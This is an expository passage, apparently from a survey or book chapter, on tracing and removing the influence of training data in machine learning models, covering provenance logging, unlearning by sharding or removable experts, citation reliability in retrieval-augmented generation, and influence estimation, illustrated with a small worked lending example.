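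ProvQML stores one table row for each feature of each person, so the same query works for any number of features. Another table holds the model, with one row per weight and an iteration counter. At each iteration, the query joins the two tables to compute each person's prediction, calculates the gradients, and writes the new weights.

Akinwale and Lee add provenance with *window functions*, which are SQL functions that compute a total for a group of rows without merging the rows. The more obvious method, joining each total back to the rows behind it, would require several additional joins inside the recursion. With window functions, the output keeps a row for each person and feature, containing the person's prediction, the person's own gradient and the total gradient. Akinwale and Lee prove that the rewritten query gives the same weights as the original.

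They call the record of one iteration *local provenance* and the records of all iterations together *global provenance*. For the lender's model, local provenance is one line of the table of gradients, and global provenance is the whole table.

The size of the global provenance is the number of data rows times the number of iterations. For three features of a dataset on bicycle rentals, this is 52,000 rows × 100 iterations, or 5.2 million rows. For a census dataset with 17 million rows, it would be 1.7 billion.

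Akinwale and Lee measured the overhead of recording provenance against Radlog, a system that trains the same models without it. In the slowest case they report, logistic regression on 4,600 emails with 57 features, training took 272.8 seconds with provenance and 54 seconds without. They couldn't get Radlog to work on their cluster, so they ran both systems on one computer with 16 GB of memory. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about larger jobs.

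Memory was the more serious constraint. Runs on the census data and on a dataset of 350,000 web pages failed because the data was too large for a single machine. Even on a cluster of seven machines with 192 GB each, ProvQML completed 100 iterations on only a quarter of the web pages.

To save memory, ProvQML discards each iteration's provenance after adding it to the global record, and relies on Spark to recompute it on request. This is reasonable for a developer debugging a model the same day. For an audit a year later, the lender would have to save every iteration's provenance to disk, or keep the data and software needed to rerun the iterations.

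Akinwale and Lee suggest that analysts can use the log to find influential rows without retraining. The lender's example is a reason for caution, because Cho ranked first in the log but Ben ranked first when the model was retrained. ProvQML shows exactly what each row contributed to each step, but the lender needs a further calculation to learn what would happen without the row.

### Subtracting a row from a trained regression

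For linear regression, this calculation can be very short. If the lender trains for long enough, w settles where the total gradient is zero, which is at Σxy / Σx². With A, B and C as the annotations of the three training rows, this is

(A⊗1 + B⊗0 + C⊗2) / (A⊗1 + B⊗4 + C⊗4).

With all three rows, w = 3/9, and without Ben's row it is 3/5. As with the average, Ben's default adds nothing to the numerator and affects the result through the denominator. The lineage of w is still the whole training set, but here the how-provenance is simple enough that we can calculate each row's influence exactly.

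Most models have no such formula, and even for linear regression it requires a lot of computation when there are many features. *PrIU* (Wu, Tannen and Davidson, 2020) instead carries provenance through the training steps.

They start by attaching a token to each row of the training data, which they treat as a matrix. When two annotated matrices are multiplied together, their tokens multiply as well. The update for the lender's model then becomes

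w ← w − 0.1 · [(A²⊗1 + B²⊗4 + C²⊗4) · w − (A²⊗1 + C²⊗2)].

The tokens are squared because each row enters twice, once as x and once as x or y. More importantly, the data and the old weight are now separate factors. The numbers 1, 4 and 4 are the rows' values of x², which training does not change.

After two steps, and if repeated use of the same row counts only once, the weight is

A⊗0.19 + C⊗0.32 − AC⊗0.06 − AB⊗0.04 − BC⊗0.08.

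This gives 0.33 with every token set to 1, and 0.45, the correct weight without Ben, when B is set to 0. Ben has no term of his own because his row has a gradient of zero until Ana's or Cho's row has moved the weight away from zero, so his row affects the weight only in combination with one of theirs.

Wu and colleagues prove that unless repeated use of a row is counted once, the annotated expression may not converge, even when the weights do. In the lender's model, the coefficient of A² would grow by 0.1 at every step indefinitely, while terms with higher powers of A canceled it out. Wu and colleagues also prove that the expected value of the expression converges under the rule that A·A = A. The rule loses the number of times the program used a row, but an auditor doesn't need that number to work out the effect of deleting the row.

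The expression above would soon become unmanageable, because a third step adds a term for ABC, and n rows can produce 2ⁿ − 1 terms. PrIU avoids this by storing the combined contribution of the rows in each batch during the original training. For the lender, these are the numbers 9 and 3. To delete Ben, PrIU subtracts his share, 4 and 0, and runs the steps again with 5 and 3. This gives 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, the same as retraining without him. PrIU still has to repeat every step, but each step uses only the stored totals and the deleted rows, however many rows remain.

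#### Straightening a curve

Logistic regression passes its predictions through an S-shaped curve to keep them between 0 and 1. This puts a function in the gradient that is neither a sum nor a product, so the data can no longer be separated from the weights. PrIU, the method by Wu and colleagues, replaces the curve with a million short straight lines and records the slope and intercept of the line used for each row at each step. The update then has the same form as in linear regression, so deletion works the same way.

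PrIU reuses the lines recorded during the original training, which included the deleted rows. Training without those rows would produce different weights along the way, so some predictions should fall on a different part of the curve. Wu and colleagues prove that the error from reusing these lines stays small as long as the deleted rows are a small fraction of the data.

#### How much time it saves

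When less than 1% of the rows were deleted, an optimized version of PrIU was up to 100 times faster than retraining for linear regression and up to about 23 times faster for logistic regression. On a set of small images with 3,072 features each, the speedup was about 2.6-fold.

On RCV1, a collection of news texts with 47,236 features, PrIU's speedup over retraining was only 10%. The data is *sparse*, meaning that nearly all its values are zero, because any one text contains few of the possible words. Retraining is already fast on sparse data because it can skip the zeros. PrIU's stored totals would replace many of those zeros with nonzero values, so Wu and colleagues did not store them for such data, and PrIU could then save little time.

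These times exclude the work of collecting the provenance, which happens during the original training. Leaving it out is fair for a lender who expects many deletions, but less so for one who expects a single request. Memory use was usually no more than five times that of ordinary training, but over 30 times higher for the images.

Even with 20% of the rows removed, PrIU's updated models were exactly as accurate as retrained ones. On HIGGS, a physics dataset with two classes, however, both methods reached an accuracy of 53%, which a poor copy of the model could easily have matched. Comparing the weights directly gives better evidence. On most of the datasets, PrIU's weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the retrained ones.

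A lender can restore most of a regression model's row-level lineage if it sets up PrIU before training. PrIU can't be applied to a finished model whose developer kept only the weights. It also doesn't cover *L1 regularization*, a common way to make a model ignore unhelpful features, because the gradient then changes abruptly and its proofs no longer hold.

### Neural networks

Akinwale and Lee leave neural networks to future work, as do Wu and colleagues, and for PrIU the obstacle is fundamental. PrIU relies on each training row staying the same throughout training. In a neural network, only the first layer receives the row itself. The second layer receives the first layer's output, which changes whenever training changes the first layer's weights. So there is no fixed quantity like Ben's 4 to store and subtract later.

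The problem goes away if the developer freezes everything except the last layer. A bank could use an existing network to turn each customer letter into a list of numbers, and then train only a logistic regression on those lists. Because the lists stay fixed, PrIU's method applies, and the bank could remove the effect of a customer's letter from the regression. The bank still couldn't inspect the data behind the existing network. Many lenders might find this acceptable, because the records they have to answer for are mostly their own.

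#### What a full log would take

If the developer trains the whole network, a log of contributions is still possible in principle, but it would be very large. A gradient contains one number for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, the gradient of a single example takes up 14 GB at two bytes per number, as much as the model itself at the same precision. If the model trains on 2 trillion text tokens in sequences of 4,000, there are 500 million examples, and the log takes up 7 billion GB, or 7 exabytes.

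This estimate assumes that the program processes each sequence once. It also treats the sequence as the smallest unit, although packing can put several documents into one sequence. To separate the documents, the program would have to compute and store a gradient for each one.

The resulting log, like the lender's table, would contain Ben's −0.252 but not the 0.192 by which the model would change without him.

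#### Compressed gradients

Nautiyal makes the log much smaller. The training program multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix, which reduces it to a short list of numbers, and saves this list with a reference to the file the example came from. In the most compact version, which covers only the last block of the network, each example takes up 2 KB. At that size, the log for the 500 million sequences would be about 1,000 GB, which fits on a single hard disk.

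A more thorough version that covers all layers added 2.6% to the time taken to fine-tune a model with a billion weights, and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. These runs were short (200 steps of eight sequences each for the smaller model), so it is hard to say how much the method would slow the full training of a large model.

A compressed gradient shows roughly how similar two examples' effects on the weights are, and Nautiyal uses this to estimate influence. But nobody can recover the original gradient from it, so the log can't be used to reproduce an update or subtract an example's contribution from one. Only the reference to the source file survives exactly, and it records derivation.

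#### Complete records of small models

Wang keeps a much more detailed record, for a much smaller model. For each of thirteen training runs of nanoGPT, it shows which training data entered which computation, when, and which gradients and weight updates resulted. Wang points out that provenance polynomials carry less information than such a record. For example, a polynomial can show that the program used Ben's row three times, but not at which steps. Unlike in a join, the order matters in training because the effect of a row depends on the weights at the time.

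Wang used the current weights and the actual update to predict whether the model's answer to each test question would stay right, stay wrong, or change in either direction after the update. These predictions were correct about 91% of the time, but they covered only one training step. The effect of Ben's row also depends on every later step, each of which would have been different without the row.

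A developer who can't store all this could again use lazy capture, keeping the data order, the code and regular checkpoints, and repeating a stretch of training when an auditor asks about it. The developer would have to reproduce the original computation exactly, or the auditor would be studying a slightly different model.

#### Networks that name a training example

*Provenance Networks* (2025) instead builds the reference to training data into the model. For each input, the network gives its usual answer and the index of the training example most likely to have contributed to that answer. The idea comes from nearest-neighbor methods, which keep the training data and answer each new case by looking up the most similar examples in it.

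If the lender used an actual nearest-neighbor method, predicting each applicant's outcome by copying that of the most similar past borrower, the copied row would be the source of the prediction. A provenance network instead predicts the index of a row, using weights that every training example helped to set. If the network rejects an applicant and returns the index of Cho's row, that row is a useful place for an auditor to start, but the lineage of the reference is still the entire training set.

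## Systems built so that data sources stay separable

A developer who expects that they must later explain or delete data can keep some of it separate from the start, instead of training the same weights on all of it. This shortens the lineage, but a model that is never trained on all of its data together may learn less from it.

### One model per shard

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, propose a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training):

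1. Divide the training set into equal *shards*, with each row in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without exchanging gradients or weights.
3. Give each new case to all the models and take a majority vote.
4. To delete a row, remove it from its shard and retrain only that shard's model.

Suppose the lender has 100,000 training rows in 10 shards. When Ben withdraws, the lender retrains one model on 9,999 rows instead of a single large model on 99,999. Training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of rows, so this is about ten times faster. Retraining also removes Ben's row completely by the standard of Bourtoule and colleagues, which requires every possible model to be exactly as likely as if his row had never been there. The standard uses likelihoods rather than one particular set of weights because training involves chance, for example in the order of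 the rows.

The saving shrinks if the lender collects requests and handles them together, since they usually fall in different shards. For N rows, S shards and K requests, the expected number of rows to retrain on is

N · (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K.

| Requests in one batch | Rows to retrain on with 10 shards | Rows to retrain on with one model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 99,999 | 10 |
| 3 | 27,097 | 99,997 | 3.7 |
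| 10 | 65,122 | 99,990 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 95,731 | 99,970 | 1.04 |

Sharding therefore stops helping at about three requests per shard. If the lender handles each request as it arrives, each still takes only a tenth of the computation needed to retrain one large model, but ten requests together take as much as retraining that model once.

*Slicing* reduces retraining a little further. The program trains on the first slice of a shard, saves a checkpoint, adds the second slice, and so on. If Ben's row is in slice 7, retraining starts from the checkpoint saved after slice 6. With 10 slices, this reduces the average computation for retraining by 30%. The reduction can't exceed a third, however many slices there are.

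Each model's lineage is now a single shard, but the lineage of a refusal is still all 100,000 rows, because all ten models vote. However, each row can change at most one vote, so no single row can decide the outcome when the models vote 7 to 3 to refuse an applicant.

The lender has to record which shard and slice each row went into and find duplicates, which may be in different shards. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves SISA's guarantee only for deletion requests that don't depend on the published models. People who withdraw because of something a model revealed about them break that condition, and the paper offers a modified scheme for such cases.

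#### The loss of accuracy

Each model learns from only a fraction of the data. On simple tasks, such as classifying shoppers by their purchases, Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points with 20 shards, but by more than 5 with more than 20. The loss was far larger on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. A single model's five best guesses included the right label 92.9% of the time, and sharding lowered this by about 16 points on average.

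With 10 shards, results were much better when every model started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and was then trained on a smaller set of images. Sharding then reduced top-1 accuracy by about 4 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by less than 1. However, this puts the ImageNet data in the lineage of all ten models, and retraining one shard doesn't remove any of it.

They also considered training a controller to weight each model's vote. The controller improved accuracy only modestly, and the lender might also have to retrain it after a deletion, so they kept the unweighted vote.

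### Modules that a data owner can withdraw

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) build a language model with a removable part for each data owner. They first train a public model with 7 billion weights on public web text. Each owner then takes a copy and adds an expert, which starts as a duplicate of the model's *feed-forward* layers (the layers that process each text token separately). The owner trains only the expert and a short list of numbers that determines when the router uses it.

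The data owner sends back the trained weights and keeps the data. If the owner is a publisher, its articles can't change the shared layers or anyone else's expert, as they could in an ordinary *mixture-of-experts* model (one with experts and a router). To withdraw the articles, the developer deletes the publisher's expert and its entry in the router, with no retraining.

Shi and colleagues tested this with seven datasets that stood in for private ones, including news, code and math. Across 31 tasks, the average score rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4. They describe the improvement as 41%, although the increase between these averages is only 24%. About half of the gain came from math and code, where the public model did very poorly. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but barely changed its other scores.

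#### What deletion guarantees

Shi and colleagues require that removing a module "guarantees complete removal" of its data. This is true of the expert's own weights, which is more than many other methods achieve. *GRIP* (2026) reports that in ordinary mixture-of-experts models, unlearning often only steers the router away from the experts that hold the unwanted knowledge. Someone with full access to the model can recover that knowledge by forcing those experts back into use.

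The guarantee doesn't cover the public model. Every expert started as a copy of part of that model and trained alongside it. If a document must be removed from the public data, the developer has to retrain the public model and then all seven experts.

A publisher's withdrawal does not cover copies of its articles in other data sources. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to remove news from the public web text, but any article the classifier missed remains part of the public model's training data after the publisher withdraws.

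An optional tuning step also weakens the guarantee. For each private dataset, a classifier learns to pick out public documents that resemble it, and the developer then tunes the entire router on those documents. The private data so affects the routing of every expert, and deleting one expert doesn't undo this. The developer could repeat the tuning without the documents chosen to resemble that expert's data, or skip the tuning, but skipping it lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

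Withdrawal also can't undo disclosure, because anyone who copied the weights beforehand still has them, and the weights can reveal private data. Given the first 32 text tokens of documents from the math data, the model with the math expert reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had never seen them. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that an owner's router entry reveals the average of the owner's private documents in numerical form, though Shi and colleagues train the entry further, which may blur that average.

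### Looking documents up instead of training on them

A developer can also leave documents out of the weights. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. The bank's mortgage assistant could look up the current lending policy this way instead of learning it during fine-tuning.

Retrieval-augmented generation amounts to a query followed by a black box. The query scores the passages in the bank's store and returns, say, the best five. Each passage keeps its label, so the lineage of this step is exact. The model then combines the passages with its weights in a way that can't be traced, so the lineage of the answer has to include the question, all five passages and all of the model's training data.

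If the bank logs what the search returned, the auditor can still tell that a policy document not among the five passages didn't supply any of the answer, unless the model had trained on it. The auditor can also test a passage's influence in seconds by removing it and asking the question again with the model's randomness switched off. If the answer stays the same, the passage wasn't necessary. But another passage or the weights may have supplied the same fact, just as either of Ben's consents is enough to keep him in the training set.

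Many such systems also add citations to their answers. The model usually generates these citations along with the rest of the answer, so an auditor has to check them before treating them as provenance.

#### Whether the source supports the sentence

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from web searches and used another model to compare each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. More searching lowered the share of supported claims, which fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 when the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150.

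The test is strict because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and counts a claim as unsupported if the checker is uncertain. Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

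An answer can also be right when its sources don't support it. In *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) examined Google's AI-written search summaries for 1,609 factual questions. About 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the cited text. Oumi sells tools for building the kind of checker used in the study, and it couldn't see exactly what text Google's model had received.

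*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models have more difficulty citing the exact passage than the right document. For an auditor, a citation to only the document is like having a value's lineage without its where-provenance.

#### Whether the model used the source

A source can support a sentence without having contributed to it. A model can write down a fact from its training and then cite whichever passage fits. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested for this with a small open model. The researchers gave the model a question and five passages and asked for one citation per sentence. They then copied four words of its answer to the end of a passage it hadn't cited and asked again.

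In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added the four words to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

The citation moved in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of sentences on two Wikipedia-based question sets, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

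Khan and Bhuyan concede another possible explanation for these figures. The altered passage does contain the words, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it. But *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) found a similar weakness inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The parts of the network that determine whether it adds a citation rely heavily on whether the question and the document mention the same names. The figures could also be too low, because a citation that didn't move may still point to a passage the model didn't use.

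An answer can also leave out sources it drew on. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and traced some of the claims in their answers to pages that the search had returned but the answer didn't cite. An auditor should therefore ask for everything the search returned.

### What separation costs

Retrieval often improves answers. Amani and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 prompts. When a model chose to search the web, an AI judge scored the factual accuracy of its answers with and without the search, out of 5. Searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's score from 2.81 to 3.50, and Grok and DeepSeek also improved, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 3.41 to 3.29. The models' training data was still mixed, however, so only the retrieved material stayed separate.

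Whether training modules separately lowers performance depends on how much computation is available. A four-part version of FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks. A model that Shi and colleagues trained on all the same data together scored 51.5, but needed twice as much computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo, which was enough for only half the data, a model trained on the combined data scored 46.3. In this comparison, separate training lowered the score, by 3.7 points, only when the developer had enough computation to train on all the data together.

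Part of the difference may come from the router. Each owner trains an expert alongside only the public one, so training never compares the news expert with the math expert. *DistMoE* (2026) finds that this makes different owners' routing scores hard to compare. Separate modules also take up memory. The eight-part FlexOlmo has 37 billion weights, and *FlexMoRE* (2026) proposes smaller experts to reduce memory use.

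Separation is harder to maintain when developers teach a model new behavior, such as calling other software. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained an expert for tool use. With the shared layers frozen, it scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no tool training. It scored 46.4 when training could also change the layers that read and produce text tokens.

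Their method, BAR, therefore lets experts change shared layers, averages the resulting versions, and trains the router on a sample of data from every domain. The combined model scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on all the data together. It was 9.7 points worse at code but 3.6 points better on safety. Morrison and colleagues suggest that when a model is trained on all domains together, later training on math and code weakens what it has learned about safety. Separate experts are also easy to upgrade. A newer code expert raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed no other category by more than 2.

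But deleting a BAR expert no longer removes all the influence of its data, because some remains in the averaged layers and the router. The developer could recompute the average without that expert, but only if they kept each expert's own version of the shared layers. They could also retrain the router, which needs little data.

Separation therefore works best when the data comes in a few large blocks that an owner might withdraw as a whole. It helps much less with a single row like Ben's, which training still mixes with the other 9,999 rows in its shard.

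## Measuring which training examples influenced an output

If the lender splits its training data into ten shards and trains one model on each, Ben's row can affect only one of the ten models. To find out how much the row affected that model, an auditor has to measure or estimate what the model would do without it. Database researchers have exact definitions for this kind of influence, at least for query results, and Ben's two consents are a good test of those definitions.

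### Causes and their responsibility

Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, call a row a *counterfactual cause* of a result if deleting that row alone removes the result. A row is an *actual cause* if it becomes a counterfactual cause once certain other rows are gone. They call those other rows a *contingency*, and use its size to define the row's *responsibility*:

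responsibility = 1 / (1 + number of rows in the smallest contingency)

A row that is not a cause has responsibility 0.

Both a2 and o2 are counterfactual causes of Ben's training row. They need no contingency, so each has responsibility 1. Deleting c2 alone changes nothing because c3 is still there, but if c3 is already gone, deleting c2 removes Ben's row. The smallest contingency for c2 is therefore {c3}, so c2 has responsibility 1/2, as does c3 by the same reasoning.

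The measure comes from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and blame*, which applies it to an election won by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch sides before any single vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

The redundant join that put Cho's application, a3, into the lineage of Ben's row doesn't affect responsibility. Ben's row doesn't depend on a3 when a2 is present, and it disappears without a2 whether or not a3 is there. Since a3 makes no difference under any contingency, its responsibility is 0.

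The result depends on which rows the auditor is willing to question. Meliou and colleagues let the user declare some rows fixed. If the auditor has verified the branch form c3 and treats it as fixed, c2 has no contingency left and its responsibility falls from 1/2 to 0. For a missing result, the user instead lists rows that might be absent by mistake. Adding either (Dov, web) or (Dov, branch) to the consents would bring Dov into the training set, so each of these absent rows has responsibility 1.

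The ranking is most useful when the lineage is long. In an example from Meliou and colleagues, a user looking for Tim Burton's films asks a film database for the genres of all films by directors named Burton, and is surprised to see "Musical". The lineage of that answer has ten rows. The film *Sweeney Todd* and three directors named Burton rank highest, with a score of 1/3 each, and *Manon Lescaut*, by the lesser-known Humphrey Burton, ranks last with 1/5. From the three directors, the user can see that the query mixed up different people. The lineage of the genre "Music" has 127 rows, which the user would have to read through without the ranking.

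#### Dividing the credit

Responsibilities don't add up to a meaningful total. For example, those of Ben's four rows add up to 3. Lloyd Shapley proposed the *Shapley value* in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its players, and the players' shares always add up to the full winnings. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) applies it to database rows.

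To compute it, you add the rows to an empty database one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change each row makes to the query result. For a monotone query, that change is always 0 or 1, as *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond* (2023) points out, so the value is the share of orders in which the row completes the result. Ben's four rows can be added in 24 orders. The consent c2 completes the result in 2 of them, those where a2 and o2 come before it and c3 comes after. The application a2 completes it in 10.

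| Row | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| a2 (application) | 1 | 5/12 |
| o2 (default) | 1 | 5/12 |
| c2 (web consent) | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| c3 (branch consent) | 1/2 | 1/12 |

Each consent has half the application's responsibility but a fifth of the application's Shapley value. The same figures apply to the refusal under the lender's old averages, because the lender refused the applicant if and only if Ben's row was in the training set.

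Computing Shapley values for a trained model requires a separate training run on every subset of the data, which is as impractical here as it was for finding the exact provenance of a refusal.

### Estimating the effect of one row

Measuring each row's effect by leaving it out takes one training run per row, so 100,000 rows need 100,000 runs. An *influence function* estimates the same effect from the finished model, without retraining.

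Take the lender's regression, which predicts wx and settles at w = 1/3. Suppose the lender reduces the importance of Ben's row from 1 to 1 − ε, so that ε = 0 is the present model and ε = 1 removes him. The weight settles where the gradients cancel:

(w − 1) + (1 − ε)·4w + (4w − 2) = 0, so w = 3 / (9 − 4ε).

The value of w is 1/3 at ε = 0 and 3/5 at ε = 1, so removing Ben raises w by 0.267. The influence function uses only the slope of w at ε = 0, which is 12/81 = 0.148, and assumes that w continues in a straight line.

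You can get the same slope without solving for w. The *Hessian* is the second derivative of the loss, meaning the rate at which the total gradient changes as w changes. Here it is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, the sum of the rows' values of x². Ben's gradient at w = 1/3 is 4/3. Without it, the other gradients no longer cancel, and w has to move by about (4/3)/9 = 0.148 to restore the balance. In a model with many weights, the Hessian is a matrix H, and the estimated change in an output when you remove a training example is

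(gradient of the output) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the example's loss).

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the average Hessian in the formula instead of the total, which changes only the scale.

In this example, the error changes the auditor's conclusion. An applicant with x = 1 scores 0.333, and the lender requires at least 0.6. The influence function predicts that removing Ben's row would raise the score to 0.481, which is still too low. The actual score would be exactly 0.6, and the applicant would get the loan.

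The estimate is too small because the Hessian of 9 still includes Ben's own 4. Without him it is 5, and (4/3)/5 = 0.267, which is exactly right. The same correction works for the other rows:

| Row removed | Gradient at w = 1/3 | Estimated change in w | Hessian without the row | True change in w | Shapley value for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.667 | −0.074 | 8 | −0.083 | 0.411 |
| Ben | 1.333 | +0.148 | 5 | +0.267 | −0.264 |
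| Cho | −0.667 | −0.074 | 5 | −0.133 | 0.186 |

The influence function gives Ana and Cho the same score, although removing Cho has a larger effect. The Shapley values rank Ana first, because w counts as 0 when there is no data and a model trained on Ana's row alone has a weight of 1. They are useful for dividing a payment among the three, but an auditor who asks what this model would have done without Ben needs the actual change from removing Ben's row.

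#### Why groups are harder

In a training set of 100,000 similar rows, Ben's share of the Hessian would be tiny, and the estimate for his row would be nearly exact. The estimates become inaccurate again when many people withdraw at once. If the lender removes both Ben and Cho, their estimated effects add up to +0.074, but retraining on Ana's row alone raises w by 0.667, nine times as much. Even the true effects of removing each one separately add up to only 0.133.

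Duplicate training examples make influence harder to measure. If two web pages contain the same mortgage guide, removing either one may not change the output, even if removing both would. An auditor who added the two separate effects would then conclude that the guide had no influence. For a database query, calculating responsibility addresses this problem by finding a contingency, a set of other records whose removal makes the result depend on the record in question. For a model, testing each candidate contingency requires another training run.

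### Do influence functions work for neural networks?

The derivation above assumes that training has brought the model to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Developers rarely train them until the weights stop changing, and the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse.

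The standard remedy is to add a constant, called *damping*, to the Hessian. With a damping of 1, the estimate for Ben becomes (4/3)/10 = 0.133, even further from the true value. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that influence estimates could be reasonably accurate for shallow networks but were often wrong for deeper ones, and that they depended on details such as the network's width and how strongly training penalized large weights.

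Bae, Ng and colleagues replied in 2022 with *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They argued that in neural networks, influence functions are poor at predicting the effect of retraining without an example. They are a good approximation of what happens when the finished model is adjusted to stop fitting that example, with a penalty for moving away from its old weights and predictions. This makes them useful to a developer who wants a list of suspicious examples to inspect, but not to an auditor who needs to know whether the applicant would have received the loan if the lender had never used Ben's data.

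#### From statistics to language models

The two approaches are older than modern machine learning. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) traces exact removal to Cook in 1977 and influence functions to Hampel's work on robust statistics in 1974. Koh and Liang applied influence functions to neural networks in 2017.

Later work on influence functions mostly reduced the computation they require. TRAK (2023) compresses each example's gradient by random projection. Grosse and colleagues (2023) first applied influence functions to large language models, using EK-FAC, an approximation that breaks the Hessian into smaller pieces that are easier to invert. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents that supported a given fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked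 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

Researchers usually test an attribution method with the *linear datamodeling score*. They remove random subsets of the training data, retrain the model without each one, and compare the changes in its loss with the method's predictions. The score is a rank correlation, so 1 means the method ordered the subsets perfectly and 0 means it did no better than chance.

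#### Near-perfect scores for fine-tuning

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the Hessian. It treats the whole training run as one long formula and works backward through every step to calculate how the output would change if an example counted slightly less. For the lender's three training steps, this gives an increase of 0.144 for Ben, compared with 0.192 from actual retraining. The slope is exact for a small change in Ben's weight, but it is less accurate for removing him entirely because he is a third of the data.

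MAGIC estimates how a model's output would change if some training examples were removed. It uses the slope of the output with respect to how much each example counts in training. When only 1% of the data is removed, this slope is almost enough to predict the change. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the actual results was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC became less accurate as the share of removed data rose toward 20%.

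Explaining one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so explaining a thousand refusals would take as much as several thousand training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes approximations that take less computation when there are many outputs to explain, tested on a language model with 92 million weights. The training program must also respond smoothly, so that doubling a small change in an example's importance roughly doubles the effect. Many standard programs don't respond this way, and adapting one can take some work.

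Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and then retrained 400 times:

| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | differentiates through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | divides training into a few segments and treats gradients as constant within each | 0.39 |
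| EK-FAC | uses the finished model and an approximate Hessian | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | uses the finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

An auditor who has only the final model and its training data could use only the two weakest methods in the table. The other two need saved checkpoints or a complete rerun of the training.

Hundreds of retraining runs are impractical for a large model, so Quirke and colleagues used a simpler test to check MAGIC on a model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens of text, some of it about biology, and used MAGIC to rank the tokens by how much they helped the model answer biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This is good evidence that the highest-ranked tokens matter as a group, but it doesn't show that the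 ranking is right for any individual token.

#### Much lower scores for full training runs

Most of a language model's abilities come from *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on general text. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to the entire pretraining of a model with 86 million weights, which learned multistep arithmetic from a mixture of web text and worked problems. The quantity that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. That growth is harmless over a hundred steps, but after 30,518 steps nearly half of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth made all the scores finite, but they barely agreed with the results of retraining (0.17 and 0.22 in two runs).

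The method worked much better over short stretches. In a model with 152 million weights, Lee and colleagues examined four windows of 100 steps each and obtained scores of 0.86 to 0.99. But the test removes only data used within a window and repeats only that window's steps, so it can't show how much of the effect remains thousands of steps later.

The rankings also applied only to one run. When Lee and colleagues trained on the same blocks of text with a different random seed, batch size or optimizer, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (at most 0.09). A developer who loses the seed or the order of the data therefore can't recreate the run and get the same ranking for individual examples. Results for whole categories of data were more stable. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the researchers removed the same amount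 of data at random.

Ilyas and Engstrom argue that most earlier methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average if the data were different, and aren't designed to explain a particular model. A developer choosing data for the next model may prefer the average. But an audit of a decision, such as a refused application, has to explain the particular model that made it, which is harder.

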